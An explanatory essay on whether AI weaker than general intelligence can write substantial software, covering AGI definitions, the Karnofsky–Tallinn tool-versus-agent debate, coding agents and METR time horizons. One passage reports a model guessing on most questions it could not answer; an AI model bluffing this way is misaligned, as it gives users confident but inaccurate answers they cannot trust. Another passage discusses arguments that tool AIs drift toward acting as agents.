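# Can AI Short of General Intelligence Write Non-Trivial Software?

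## The question and where it arose

Computers have helped people write programs since the 1950s, and for most of that time people have disagreed about how far that help can go. Some hold that a machine able to write substantial software unaided would already have general intelligence, because the work takes so much of what a human mind does, such as guessing what a client means, inventing a design, and noticing that a plan has gone wrong. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means the ability to do most intellectual tasks a person can do, including unfamiliar ones. Others regard programming as one skill among many, and think a machine could become good at writing software while staying poor at most other things, just as chess programs beat every human player but can do nothing else.

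### The two theses

Call the first position the negative thesis: no system weaker than general intelligence can produce non-trivial software without human programmers. The positive thesis is its denial: at least one such system can. Let W(x) stand for "x is weaker than general intelligence" and P(x) for "x can produce non-trivial software without human programmers". Then the two positions are:

- Negative thesis: for every x, if W(x), then not P(x).
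- Positive thesis: there is an x with both W(x) and P(x).

Once the terms are defined, exactly one of these theses is true. A single example is enough to establish the positive thesis, but no number of failures can establish the negative one, because it covers every system that someone could build, including those that nobody has built yet. The negative thesis therefore needs a general argument. Its defenders usually argue for an equivalent claim, that any system that can write such software is not weaker than general intelligence.

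The word "can" needs a restriction too. It has to mean something like writing the software on request, with some regularity, for a task that somebody has set. Otherwise, a program that outputs random characters would count, since it would eventually produce a working spreadsheet.

The answer depends on three notions, the first of which is "weaker than general intelligence". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) complain that executives, politicians and activists all talk about AGI without agreeing on what it is. They also doubt one common definition, an AI that can do everything a human can do, because humans may not be fully general either. By that definition, a superb programming system that cannot follow a film plot is weaker than general intelligence, so it is easy to defend answering yes. If general intelligence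 is defined so loosely that the ability to program is enough for it, the answer is no by definition, and we learn nothing about machines.

"Non-trivial" is just as elastic. A compiler, the program that translates a programmer's text into instructions for the processor, can produce millions of instructions in a few minutes. If that output counts as non-trivial software, the question was settled decades ago. A test that requires writing a new operating system would exclude most professional programmers too.

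The phrase "without human programmers" can be read strictly or loosely. Somebody has to want the program and describe it, and programmers have long objected that a description precise enough to leave nothing open is itself a program, so whoever wrote it was programming. Under a strict reading, that objection rules out every case. A loose reading counts a program as the machine's own work even if a person guided it through a hundred corrections. A fair number of disputes on this subject seem to be between people who read the phrase differently.

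### How software gets made

Programming involves several steps, and part of the trouble is that outsiders picture only one of them, typing code. Suppose a dental practice wants its patients to book appointments online. Someone first has to find out what the practice wants by talking to the receptionist, who may not mention until the second meeting that one of the dentists takes no new patients on Fridays. Next, they write a specification, which uses ordinary language, examples, tests or logic to state what the program must do. Before writing the code, they also have to design the program by deciding where to store the bookings, how the parts exchange data, and what happens when two patients claim the same slot in the same second.

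Testing means running the program and comparing what it does with what it should do. This requires a test oracle, which is any way to determine whether a program's output is right, such as a test suite (a collection of inputs with known correct results) or an existing program to compare with. A second programmer usually reviews the code for faults that tests miss, such as security holes or passages that will be hard to understand later. Maintenance begins at release and continues for as long as the program is in use.

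Nobody goes through these steps once and in order. A failing test may show that nobody specified whether a cancelled slot becomes free again, and then someone has to go back to the receptionist. Much of the work also lies outside coding. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named eight tasks that advanced AI would perform in developing new AI services. Four come before any development: modelling human concerns, interpreting requests, suggesting implementations and asking for clarification. Three come after release: monitoring, assessing user feedback and upgrading. The remaining task, developing and testing, is what most people call programming.

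The list matters for the two theses because a machine might do well at some steps and badly at others. A system that turns a finished specification into working code has automated coding. Whether it has also replaced the programmer depends on who wrote the specification and how much programming writing it required.

### Language models, coding agents and harnesses

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next piece of text. Engineers split text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the numbers to lower the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over an enormous body of text, which makes the actual next tokens more probable. To generate text, software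 picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The training text includes a great deal of published code, so the model can generate code the same way it generates prose. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further on tasks with checkable results, for instance by rewarding code that passes its tests.

By itself, such a model only produces text. It cannot run the programs it writes or find out whether they crash. When someone copies its code into a file, tries it and decides whether to keep it, the model is being used as assistive AI, a system that gives suggestions or results and leaves decisions and actions to the person using it.

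A coding agent is a language model run in a loop in which it edits files, runs programs and reacts to the results. The loop is an ordinary program, often a short one. It sends the model a text containing the task and a description of the available commands. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file, and the loop carries it out and adds the file's contents to the text. The model might then change one line and run the test suite. If a test fails, the loop adds the error message to the text from which the model predicts its next step. This continues until the model signals that it has finished, or until the time or money runs out.

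The loop is part of the harness, the human-made surroundings of a coding agent, which also include its tools, tests and instructions. The same model can do better in one harness than in another, and a thorough test suite gives the agent a test oracle that somebody had to write. When an agent delivers a working program, the people who built the harness therefore deserve some of the credit. Judging whether "the system" is weaker than general intelligence, or worked without programmers, requires first deciding how much of the harness counts as part of it.

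### The history in outline

In the 1950s, "automatic programming" meant what a compiler does. IBM's FORTRAN, released in 1957, let scientists write formulas and have the computer produce the machine instructions, and programmers responded by writing bigger programs. Researchers later went further with program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that satisfies a specification. Industry also kept returning to the idea, sometimes to skepticism. *Programming without Programmers?*, a post by the venture capital firm USV from before language models were good at code, quotes a reply from someone who had been hearing the promise for around 25 years and who brought up HyperCard, Apple's 1987 kit for building small applications.

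The question entered the debate about AI risk through a phone call and some emails, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who helped build Skype. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn were arguing about the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of AGI. Karnofsky imagined that people might discover how to turn data into good predictions and program the method into a computer, which would then far outdo them at prediction without ever rewriting itself. Tallinn asked how powerful such a predictor could be, and in particular whether it could "program computers better than humans". Karnofsky answered that a computer better than people at writing an AGI would probably already be an AGI.

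Karnofsky (2012) returned to the subject a year later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposing that AI could stay a tool like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent, in his terms, would carry out the best action it had computed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied a month later. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued among other things that a planner able to beat humanity's best solutions to hard problems would have to do computer science research and write its own code. How general a system is and how much it does unprompted are separate matters, and Karnofsky's tool was supposed to be generally intelligent. The debate was therefore not about narrow AI, meaning a system that performs well in one domain or a few and cannot transfer that ability to most others. LessWrong's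 *Tool AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum where both essays appeared, confirms that the term usually refers to AGI.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern later argued that tools would lose out to agents. He wrote that agents save the time people spend approving each step, and can learn and reason better because they choose for themselves what to compute, what data to collect and which outside software to use. The move from code suggestions in a chat window to coding agents fits that argument rather well.

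In 2015, members of an online forum discussed a type of neural network that had learned to caption photographs and, when trained on source code, to generate more code. One member thought describing a picture in text was similar to writing code to solve a problem. Another replied that the network's output only looked like code.

In his 2019 report, Drexler reframed the question by describing a growing collection of specialised services, including one for developing new services, instead of a single machine with general intelligence.

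Then, in 2025 and 2026, coding agents became good enough that people could argue about actual programs, some of them large. By December 2025 Brooker (2025), an Amazon engineer who works on AI agents, had declared in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* that specification was the future of programming. A post on the blog Haskell for all argued against this view. The blogger had followed a suggestion from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to have a coding agent build a program called Symphony from a published specification, and concluded that generating code this way "doesn't even reliably work". The post's deeper complaint is that directing agents only moves the labour of programming elsewhere and requires the same precision, which is the programmers' old objection about exact descriptions applied to coding agents. One programmer's trial is weak evidence of what agents can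 do at their best, but the complaint about precision would apply even if the trial had succeeded.

### Why the disputants care

The people in this debate cared about the question mainly because of its consequences for AI research, which consists largely of writing code to prepare data, train models and run experiments. If a system short of general intelligence can write that code, AI research could become largely automatic before general intelligence exists. If the negative thesis is right, the first machine that can take over the programmers' work will already be an AGI.

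Drexler's account relies on an interval in which AI can write non-trivial software but is not yet generally intelligent. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler 2019), a set of slides for a January 2019 workshop, describes research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate", and automating them as a path to technology that speeds up its own improvement. No single machine has to rewrite itself. In his report, Drexler added that self-transforming agents would be harder to build than the services and so do not lie on the shortest path. He was cautious about full automation, though, and expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come".

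The practical issue for Karnofsky and Tallinn was whether to pay for safety research in 2011. Karnofsky thought it overwhelmingly likely that people using narrow AI would make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. Tallinn accepted that this might happen but wanted a plausible account of how. He expected developers to use early versions of an AGI to build its successors, much as programmers use compilers to compile compilers.

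Even if AI short of general intelligence can write non-trivial software, that doesn't settle how much automatic programming would speed up research. Gwern invokes Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show why a human overseer slows a fast machine down, and the same rule applies to research. If coding takes up a fraction p of the time and a machine makes it s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). If coding takes half the time, even instant coding only doubles the pace, as long as the rest of the work stays the same. Karnofsky didn't think programming was the main obstacle to a machine improving itself. He thought the hard part would be improving on a method of prediction that evolution had reached through millions of years of trial and error. Tallinn thought evolution had left plenty of room for improvement, since it selected for the survival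 of genes and was limited to materials very unsuitable for computing.

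## What counts as weaker than general intelligence

The word "general" covers both how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can do. A chess program plays superbly but can do nothing else. A bright twelve-year-old can do hundreds of things, but almost none of them at a professional's level. Which of the two is weaker depends on how much weight breadth is given, and much of the disagreement over whether some AI is general is about that weighting.

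### Performance and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews nine existing definitions of AGI, then puts performance and breadth on separate axes. For performance, it compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in it. For breadth, it distinguishes narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

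| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | not rated | compiler, calculator | people hired online for small tasks |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
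| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so a few brilliant results don't raise it. In symbols, let T be the set of cognitive tasks and r(x, t) the percentile that system x reaches among adults skilled at task t. The share of tasks on which x reaches at least percentile q is

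B_q(x) = |{t in T : r(x, t) ≥ q}| / |T|

and a Competent AGI is a system whose B₅₀ is close to 1. How close, Morris and colleagues decline to say. They expect the bar to be very high but below 100%, since individual people aren't consistent across all tasks either. They don't list the tasks in T. It is easier to show that something is not an AGI at a given level: find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

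The chatbots of 2023 appear in the grid twice. They have a narrow rating of Competent for a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, and a general rating of "Emerging AGI" because they were only Emerging at most others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports only the narrow rating, as if Morris and colleagues had left the chatbots out of the general column.

The name "Emerging AGI" is misleading, because such a system is not yet an AGI in the usual sense. Morris and colleagues think the Competent level fits most earlier definitions best. If general intelligence begins there, then "weaker than general intelligence" covers both narrow systems and broad systems that are mediocre at most of what they do. The negative thesis has to hold for both kinds, though people often argue about it as if only the narrow ones mattered.

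Two columns are a crude measure of breadth, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaced them with graded levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, the five levels depend on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse those tasks are.

### A scored definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult: the AI must be at least as versatile and as proficient in mental tasks as such a person. It scores an AI on ten abilities worth 10 points each, and an AI needs all 100 points to count as AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of intelligence testing.

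| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The list doesn't include programming. It also leaves out physical skills, because the aim is to measure the mind, not the quality of the robot. In 2011, Jaan Tallinn, one of the paper's many authors, had counted programming among the things a full AGI must do.

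Both models scored zero on memory storage, so neither could retain what it learned from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues note that people work around this by feeding a model enormous amounts of text at once, such as all the code of a project. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. They also say the total score can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would be badly impaired.

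*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (a 2025 rescoring of the same results) addresses this with the geometric mean, (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n), which is more sensitive to low scores than the ordinary average. On general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four areas and zero in the fifth, culture, so its ordinary average is 80 but its geometric mean is 6.3. (A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the calculation evidently replaces it with a tiny number.) GPT-5, with half marks for culture, drops only from 90 to 87.1. How much one very low score should count is a matter of judgment, but the example shows how far a verdict of "nearly general" can depend on the averaging method.

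Either way, GPT-5 was weaker than general intelligence by this definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, concludes the same about the systems tested in 2025. It adds that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough.

The 2025 paper scores no model later than GPT-5, so it doesn't cover the models of late 2026. Google DeepMind has since published its own measuring scheme. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including learning, attention, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. It proposes giving unpublished tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculating the percentage of people the AI beats on each faculty. The scheme is still a plan,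 since the paper's three profiles are of hypothetical systems and several faculties don't have good tests yet.

### Circular definitions

If the ability to write substantial software is enough to make a system general, then the thesis that weaker AI cannot write such software is true by definition. Nothing a machine did could disprove it, because a defender of the thesis would reclassify even a system that had written an operating system as general.

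Hardly anyone states the definition outright. People tend to assume it after an agent delivers a large program, when they conclude that the agent must have been general all along. That conclusion may be right, but it needs evidence from outside programming, because otherwise the same fact is used as both the test and the result.

A definition of AGI can mention programming without this defect. Morris and colleagues list five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed for recognising AGI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form, and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. This standard implies that any AGI can program, whereas the negative thesis claims the converse, that any system that can program is an AGI. A system that wrote the 10,000 lines but couldn't follow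 the film would still be a counterexample to the negative thesis.

The definition can also bias the answer the other way, toward yes. Late in the 2011 emails published as Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn proposed that for the rest of the discussion "AGI" should mean a system better than the best human teams at every intellectual task. That was reasonable for a debate about superhuman planners, but here it would make the positive thesis far too easy to establish, because a machine that matched a good professional at programming and everything else would still count as "weaker".

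An older argument against treating programming as the test comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. He argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence, because enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. If this holds for programming, which has an enormous supply of examples, a system could be excellent at programming and still not be general. His argument shows only that this is possible, not how much programming skill training data can produce.

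### Karnofsky's remark and Tallinn's dilemma

In May 2011, Karnofsky said that a computer better than a human at writing an AGI program is probably already an AGI. He had an argument for this, although the remark can sound like the circular definition. A program can teach itself chess by trial and error because its designers know the rules and can simulate millions of games. Karnofsky couldn't see how that would work for general intelligence, which seemed to need a perfect simulation of the real world. So, he argued, the designers of a program that writes better AGIs would first have to formalise what general intelligence is, or the program couldn't tell a good modification from a bad one, and anyone who understood that much could write the AGI directly.

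Karnofsky's argument is about one very unusual piece of software. Applying it to non-trivial software in general requires assuming that ordinary programs are as hard to evaluate as minds, which he never said. A tester can check whether a booking system gives two patients the same slot without a theory of intelligence.

The premise about formalising intelligence looks weaker now than it did in 2011, even for AGI programs. Burnell and colleagues, who work at one of the companies that build the most capable models, write that there is still no agreement on how to operationalise general intelligence, yet the models have become much better. In June 2011, Karnofsky imagined a specialised "philosopher AI" that could do philosophy at a superhuman level and nothing else. If an AI could do philosophy without other mental abilities, it is hard to see why one couldn't program without them.

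Tallinn objected to the planner Karnofsky had in mind, which would report its recommendations and leave the acting to people. Tallinn wrote that this planner was either a narrow AI, safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial such as programming or predicting people, or a fully general system that only seemed safe because they were picturing it at work in a narrow domain.

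Because Tallinn wrote "programming or predicting people", a machine that is superb at programming but very bad at predicting people would be narrow on his own terms. It would also be the kind of machine the positive thesis describes. In a later email, Tallinn mentioned knowing lots of people, himself included, who were good at programming and bad at predicting a world full of intelligent agents. So the dilemma gives the negative thesis no support, whatever its force as an argument about safety.

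Karnofsky didn't accept that his planner had to be narrow. He replied that predicting individual humans precisely might be impossible at any level of intelligence, just as people can't predict an insect very precisely despite being much smarter than it. By the same reasoning, a system's failure at a task is weak evidence about its generality unless people can do the task, which is why both Google DeepMind schemes compare systems with people rather than with perfect performance.

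General systems now routinely work in narrow domains. A company can take a language model that discusses medieval history and put it in a harness where it only edits code. Judged as a product, it looks narrow. Morris and colleagues insist on rating a system by what it could do, whatever its owners use it for, so classifying a coding product by their rule means taking the model out of its harness and testing it on other tasks. Tallinn's dilemma also left out systems that are broad but mediocre at most things. There were no good examples of these in 2011, but they have been the main case since 2023.

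### Four systems

A program that works out a spreadsheet formula from a few examples of the desired result may do this better than most office workers. It can do nothing else, so it is narrow by every definition here.

An image captioner is also fairly easy to classify as weaker than general intelligence. Morris and colleagues classify PaLI, a system that answers questions about pictures, as Competent narrow AI. Hendrycks and colleagues count captioning as one of five abilities that make up visual perception, which is worth 4 of the 100 points on their scale. A flawless captioner with no other abilities would therefore score less than 4.

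A 2024 code assistant built on a model of roughly GPT-4's class is harder to classify. The same model could draft a letter or explain photosynthesis, so "narrow" describes it poorly, and it would count as an Emerging AGI on the grid. But it was still clearly weaker than general intelligence, with a score nearer 27 than 100, so anything it could program without a programmer's help would support the positive thesis even though it wasn't a narrow AI.

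The remaining cases are the frontier models of late 2026, the most capable available, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. People seriously disagree about whether these count as weaker than general intelligence.

### Are the models of 2026 general?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, announced the AGI era and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, followed with "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept, a matter of the company's mission, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site.

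Marcus replied to Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* agrees with Huang on the substance and accuses Marcus of changing his standard, because he helped write the 2025 definition and then switched to ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of those tasks look more like superintelligence. The criticism has some merit, but the 2025 definition wouldn't support Huang's claim unless somebody scored Astra on it.

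The essay on 虎嗅网 argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived, because the dispute would end if a machine had achieved it. That seems wrong, because people who mean different things by the term will keep disagreeing whatever the machine does.

The best evidence that these models are general comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize organisation. A system enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions and has to work out the goal and how the environment behaves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both of which preceded Astra. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness. It reached 99.9% with an adapter that keeps OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The puzzles don't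 involve programming, and they test the ability to learn an unfamiliar task on the spot, which is a large part of what Morris and colleagues mean by general. ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is relevant to the memory problem. An adapter that carries reasoning forward resembles the contortions that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and the 虎嗅网 essay reports that Astra discards the notations it invents when a task ends and can't build on them in the next. Burnell and colleagues would still rate the whole system, including the adapter. They admit that, awkwardly, a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

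The most impressive results are in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. OpenAI also presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society fairly points out that the proof is the internal model's work, and that what several systems can do together doesn't show what any one of them can do alone.

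GPT-6 Astra scores lower outside mathematics. It got 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office procedures. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, the Chinese commentator 吴 (2026) interprets this pattern to mean that Astra approaches or beats people where rules are clear and answers checkable, but still often fails at long, vaguely specified work. The scores fit that interpretation, but they are success rates rather than percentiles, so we can't tell whether 41.4% on AutomationBench is above or below the median without knowing how ordinary office workers would do.

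Another weak point is recognizing what one doesn't know. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested the factual knowledge of GPT-6.2 Astra and found that, at maximum effort, the model guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Yet its accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. Even a well-informed colleague would be a liability if they bluffed that often, and a model that does so can't get full marks for memory retrieval under the 2025 definition.

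Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

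Real hardware is harder. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, covers a trial with two-armed robots, with thirty runs planned for each of 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first AI in the trial to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier valid attempts.

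Most adults would find spreading out a T-shirt easier than any problem in FrontierMath. Models' failures at such physical tasks don't count against them on either of the main definitions of general intelligence, since both leave out physical skill. Their successes are some evidence of generality, because a narrow system doesn't beat specialized systems in a field outside its own. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) presents an evaluation company's index of robot control, on which general language models rank first and second, ahead of every system with an architecture dedicated to the job.

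So the late-2026 models are not narrow, and it is a mistake to cite their programs as the work of narrow AI. Whether they are weaker than general intelligence depends on the definition. By the 2025 definition they almost certainly are, because of their problems with memory and bluffing. It is much less clear whether they have reached Competent AGI, which means matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and nobody has run the broad comparison with people that would settle it. A program written by one of these models therefore supports the positive thesis only if the model is weaker than general intelligence. The same program would be much stronger evidence if GPT-5 had written it, and stronger still if a weaker model had.

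### Leaving programming out of the test

Judging generality on tasks other than programming avoids the circularity. A system is weaker than general intelligence if, on a substantial share of the non-programming tasks in the set T, it does worse than the median adult skilled at them. Its programming ability is measured separately, so any combination of the two results is possible, and evidence could overturn either thesis.

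Both measurements must be of the same system. Otherwise, a model could get credit for the generality of a more capable related model, as Astra would if it were credited with the internal model's work on Navier–Stokes. The remaining tasks must also extend well beyond mathematics. Computers can check answers in both mathematics and programming, so developers can train for both in much the same way, and a system that excelled at these two and little else would still be rather narrow.

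A harder problem is that a good programmer can turn other tasks into programming. The models in the humanoid test carried code from practice into the scored scenes, so some of their skill with the robot was presumably skill at writing software. Morris and colleagues would still count it, because they rate what a system achieves and not how, which seems the fairer rule. But under that rule breadth and programming ability will tend to rise together, which gives the negative thesis some support that doesn't depend on definitions. The size of the effect depends on how many tasks can be done by writing code. Tidying a simulated kitchen apparently can be, at least sometimes, but remembering what the dentist's receptionist said last week, or realising that she left something out, may not be.

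## What counts as non-trivial software

A system weaker than general intelligence may still be able to write a program that adds two numbers, and nobody thinks this refutes the claim that such systems can't write non-trivial software. The dispute therefore needs a standard for which programs count as non-trivial. People have at least six measures in mind, usually without saying which, and each gives badly wrong results for some programs.

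### Length, information and novelty

Counting lines of code is the oldest and easiest measure, and companies still use it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how coding agents affect the company's research, includes lines of code changed among the outputs. But a trivial program can be long. For example, a program could test whether a number is even by listing every number up to a million with its answer, one per line, when a competent programmer would do it in a single line.

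A better idea is to count only what the programmer had to add. Imagine sending a finished program p to a colleague who already has its specification s. The colleague can work some of it out unaided, so the message needs to contain only the rest. The conditional description length K(p | s) is the length, in bits, of the shortest message from which a computer can reconstruct p exactly, given s:

K(p | s) = min { length(m) : U(m, s) = p }

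U is a fixed computer that runs the message m as a program on input s. The million-line evenness test now scores close to zero because a short loop can print it.

This measure fails on programs that are easy to describe but hard to find. One example is the shortest sequence of processor instructions that sorts three numbers. A computer can reconstruct it from a message meaning "try every sequence, shortest first, and keep the first one that always works", plus a few bits to pick the right one if several are equally short. The message stays short however long the search takes. Limiting the computer's running time would fix this, but the value would then depend on the limit and be impractically slow to calculate.

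The measure also gives the same program a higher score when the specification is vaguer. If the dentist from the earlier example says only that patients should be able to book online, every colour and button label in the finished program counts as information beyond the specification.

Novelty is much the same measure, except that the colleague now has the specification and every published program. A copied program rightly scores almost nothing. But a hospital's payroll system also scores low because it consists largely of familiar parts, even though a team might need a year to make them fit together. A useless program that prints the results of ten thousand coin tosses scores high.

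### Use and maintenance

In March 2016 a programmer withdrew a routine called left-pad from a public library of JavaScript code, and thousands of other projects could no longer be built. The routine was eleven lines long and added spaces to the start of a piece of text. If software were judged by how much others use it, left-pad would rank far above a program that steers a single space probe.

Maintainability is whether other programmers can keep a program working as its surroundings change. Passing tests doesn't guarantee it. In the SWE-bench benchmark, models fix reported faults in real open-source projects, and a fix counts as passing if the tests pass. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the passing changes over code quality and broken conventions.

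But maintainability is a poor measure of non-triviality. A program that prints a greeting is easy to maintain, yet trivial. The programs that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in 1976 to prove the four-colour theorem, about colouring maps, ran for more than a thousand hours and were no longer needed once the proof was complete. Maintainability is better treated as a mark of quality, which programs of any size can have or lack.

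### The time a skilled person would need

Measuring software by how long a person would take to write it works well for several of the awkward cases, since the evenness test takes a minute and the payroll system takes years of work. The time horizon, one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress, is also based on human time.

The time a task takes humans overstates its difficulty when the work is large but repetitive. A team would need years to translate a million lines from one old programming language into another by fixed rules, yet a translator program could do it in minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, excludes some of this work by defining a task as a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Under that definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done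 a thousand times.

METR's time horizon uses human time to measure an AI's ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, which has three steps.

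METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and get much the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, they earned extra for speed or success, and failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or took more than eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

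The models then attempt the tasks as coding agents, currently six times each. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI republishes the results, notes that most models ran in METR's own harness. A horizon therefore describes a model running in a particular harness.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model, which relates its chance of success p to the logarithm of the human time t:

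ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × (ln h − ln t)

The fit finds two numbers, h and k. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, the odds are four to one, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/k).

METR puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, at 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These figures imply that k is about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 roughly a 26% chance on an eight-hour task and a 99% chance on a task that takes a person about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

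GPT-5 can write two-hour programs or only twenty-five-minute ones, depending on how reliably it must succeed. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Because the fitted curve has only two parameters, a model that improves only on very long tasks gets a flatter curve. Its 80% horizon can then fall even though the model has not become worse at any task.

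### The latest horizons

The newest time horizon is about a working week. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of that length. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months when Kwa and colleagues measured the trend from 2019. The new suite contains much longer tasks than the old one, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

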